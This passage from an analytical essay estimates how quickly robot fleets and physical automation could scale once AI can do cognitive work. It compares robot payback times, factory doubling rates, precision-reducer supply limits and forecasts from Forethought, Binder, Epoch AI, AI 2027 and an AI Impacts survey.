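If *f* is 20%, *T* is about 1.1 years, and if *f* is 50%, *T* is about 1.6 years. Even if factory costs made up the whole price, *T* would be only 2.0 years. These results match Forethought's range of one to two years. Forethought also guesses that human thinking might make up half the cost of building a robot. Because AI could replace that thinking, Forethought lowers its estimate to about a year or less.

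The estimate is sensitive to the robot's speed. A robot that worked around the clock at a sixth of an average worker's pace would do only $20,000 of work a year and take five years to repay $100,000, before any repairs. Price matters just as much. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock, which pays for itself in six weeks. At a sixth of the speed, it would take about eight months. Neither calculation includes much idle time, though real fleets have plenty. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger.

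Forethought also estimates how long American factories take to produce goods worth as much as their own buildings and equipment. Its appendix gives manufacturing's 2022 output as $2.6 billion and its capital as $5.4 billion, but both figures should be in trillions. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reposts US Bureau of Economic Analysis data, puts the sector's fixed assets at $5,464 billion. The sector's value added (its output minus the goods and services it buys from others) was $2,650 billion, according to Commerce Department data cited by Opportimes (2026). The error doesn't affect the result, since 5,464 / 2,650 is still about 2.1 years.

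That ratio is only a rough guide to how fast machines could copy themselves. It counts food and medicine production, which doesn't help build factories, and omits the capital in the mines and power plants that manufacturing depends on. Human labor also accounts for about half the cost of making physical capital. Forethought expects round-the-clock operation to outweigh this, and better management by AI to shorten the doubling time further.

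Binder deals with the missing industries by using government tables that record what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. He calculates the fastest rate at which they could all grow together if robots did the work and the economy reinvested everything it made. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If people consumed half of it, output would double every 20 months.

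These rates apply to an economy that is already automated. Binder expects today's economy to take several years to double its total output, because it has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time. His model also assumes a planner who directs each industry's output to its best use, which real investors would do less well.

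Binder has a good reply to the objection that some tasks will resist automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. This assumes that the workers could learn the remaining work, which would take time for an accountant retraining as an electrician, for example.

### Current production

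Robots have multiplied much more slowly so far. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double, according to Forethought. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière 2026, Epoch AI) estimates that manufacturers produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Annual output of humanoids was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base and mainly for research and marketing. Annual output of robotic arms, which do useful work in large numbers, was about 570,000 and doubling only every eight years.

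Most humanoid robot parts are plentiful. The main exception is the precision reducer, a set of gears that converts a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. Manufacturers worldwide make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so either type would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers bought the entire supply. Hands with many motors could need far more reducers, in smaller sizes that suppliers may not be ready to make in bulk.

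Suppliers need months or years to expand. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if funding is unlimited, and usually two years or more elsewhere. Converting a car plant in the United States takes six to ten months. Wartime precedents are somewhat encouraging. During the Second World War, annual growth in American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, but the synthetic rubber industry needed four years to grow from almost nothing.

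Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027 because robots had become capable of most manual work, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Three million robots working around the clock at human speed would do the work of 9 million people on ordinary shifts. For comparison, American manufacturing had 15.2 million employees in 2022, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

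Those estimates assume that ordinary people run the expansion and that robots don't help to build robots. If robots did help, growth could continue at roughly Forethought's rate. A stock of 4 million robots would reach a billion after eight doublings, and a billion robots could do about as much as most of the world's workers. At one doubling a year, reaching a billion would take eight years. Forethought expects the growth rate itself to double after every one to five doublings, as production becomes cheaper. If it doubled after every three, the eight doublings would take five years.

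### AI-directed workers in the meantime

People could fill part of this gap by working under AI direction, the first of Forethought's three stages. Forethought's tenfold estimate rests on rough evidence. American laborers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, the best workers within a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Forethought cites no data for the further doubling it expects from office workers who take manual jobs.

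The gains from better workers and better firms overlap, since top firms are productive partly because they employ better workers. Pay also varies for reasons that AI advice can't change, such as location or danger. And a former accountant who is told through an earpiece which wire to connect still lacks an electrician's manual skill.

Equipment is another limit. American manufacturers have about $360,000 of fixed assets for each employee. If the workforce doubled, factories would have to spend trillions of dollars on new equipment or run existing machines longer. Night shifts could add a good deal of output in plants that now close in the evening, but not in those that already run continuously.

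A much smaller gain would still matter. If AI made American factory workers 50% more productive, the effect would be like adding 7.6 million workers, or about 2.5 million robots running day and night at human speed. That number of robots is within the range that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable for annual production in 2030. Companies could start using AI this way as soon as they had the software, phones and willing workers. This would shorten the delay in output, but the economy would still depend on people. It would bring full automation closer only by helping to build robots and record training data.

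### What the forecasts count as success

Forecasts of the lag differ partly because they measure different things. In November, the AI Futures Project forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without it. The project also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Neither event requires a capable robot, so the lag starts from these dates.

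In the best-known survey, AI researchers appear to predict that physical automation will lag far behind cognitive automation. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, and a 50% chance of the full automation of labor, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, by 2116.

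The 69-year gap mainly shows that the wording of a question can change an expert's answer by decades. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so consistent answers would have been much closer together. The gap doesn't measure how long robots will need to catch up, because "every task" already includes plumbing and surgery. Both questions were also about what would be possible, not what companies would have adopted, and the survey came before the rapid progress of 2026.

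Roboticists also disagree. Wang Xingxing expects a breakthrough in embodied AI within one or two years, while Brooks expects humanoids with even minimal dexterity to take more than ten years to become profitable. Both could be right, since a breakthrough might be a robot that handles unfamiliar tasks in a demonstration, but a profitable robot also has to be cheap, safe and durable.

| Forecast | What has to happen | When |
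|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Wang Xingxing | A breakthrough in embodied AI | 2027 or 2028 |
| AI 2027 | Special economic zones make a million robots a month | End of 2028, a year after superintelligence |
| Denain and Rivière | Factories make 1.5–3 million humanoids a year | End of 2030, if demand surges at the end of 2027 |
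| Binder | The economy's physical output doubles | Several years after AI can do all human cognitive work |
| Brooks | Humanoids with minimal dexterity become profitable | After 2035 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | Even odds by 2116 |

In AI 2027, the fastest of these scenarios, factories produce a million robots a month. If these were humanoids like those in Denain and Rivière's parts list, they would need 72 million planetary reducers a year, 24 times current output. Denain and Rivière consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible over about three years of very high demand, but AI 2027 allows only one year. Superintelligent planners might meet that deadline by designing robots that need fewer reducers or converting other gear factories, but workers would still have to install the machines, and the first robots would still have to be tested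 for durability.
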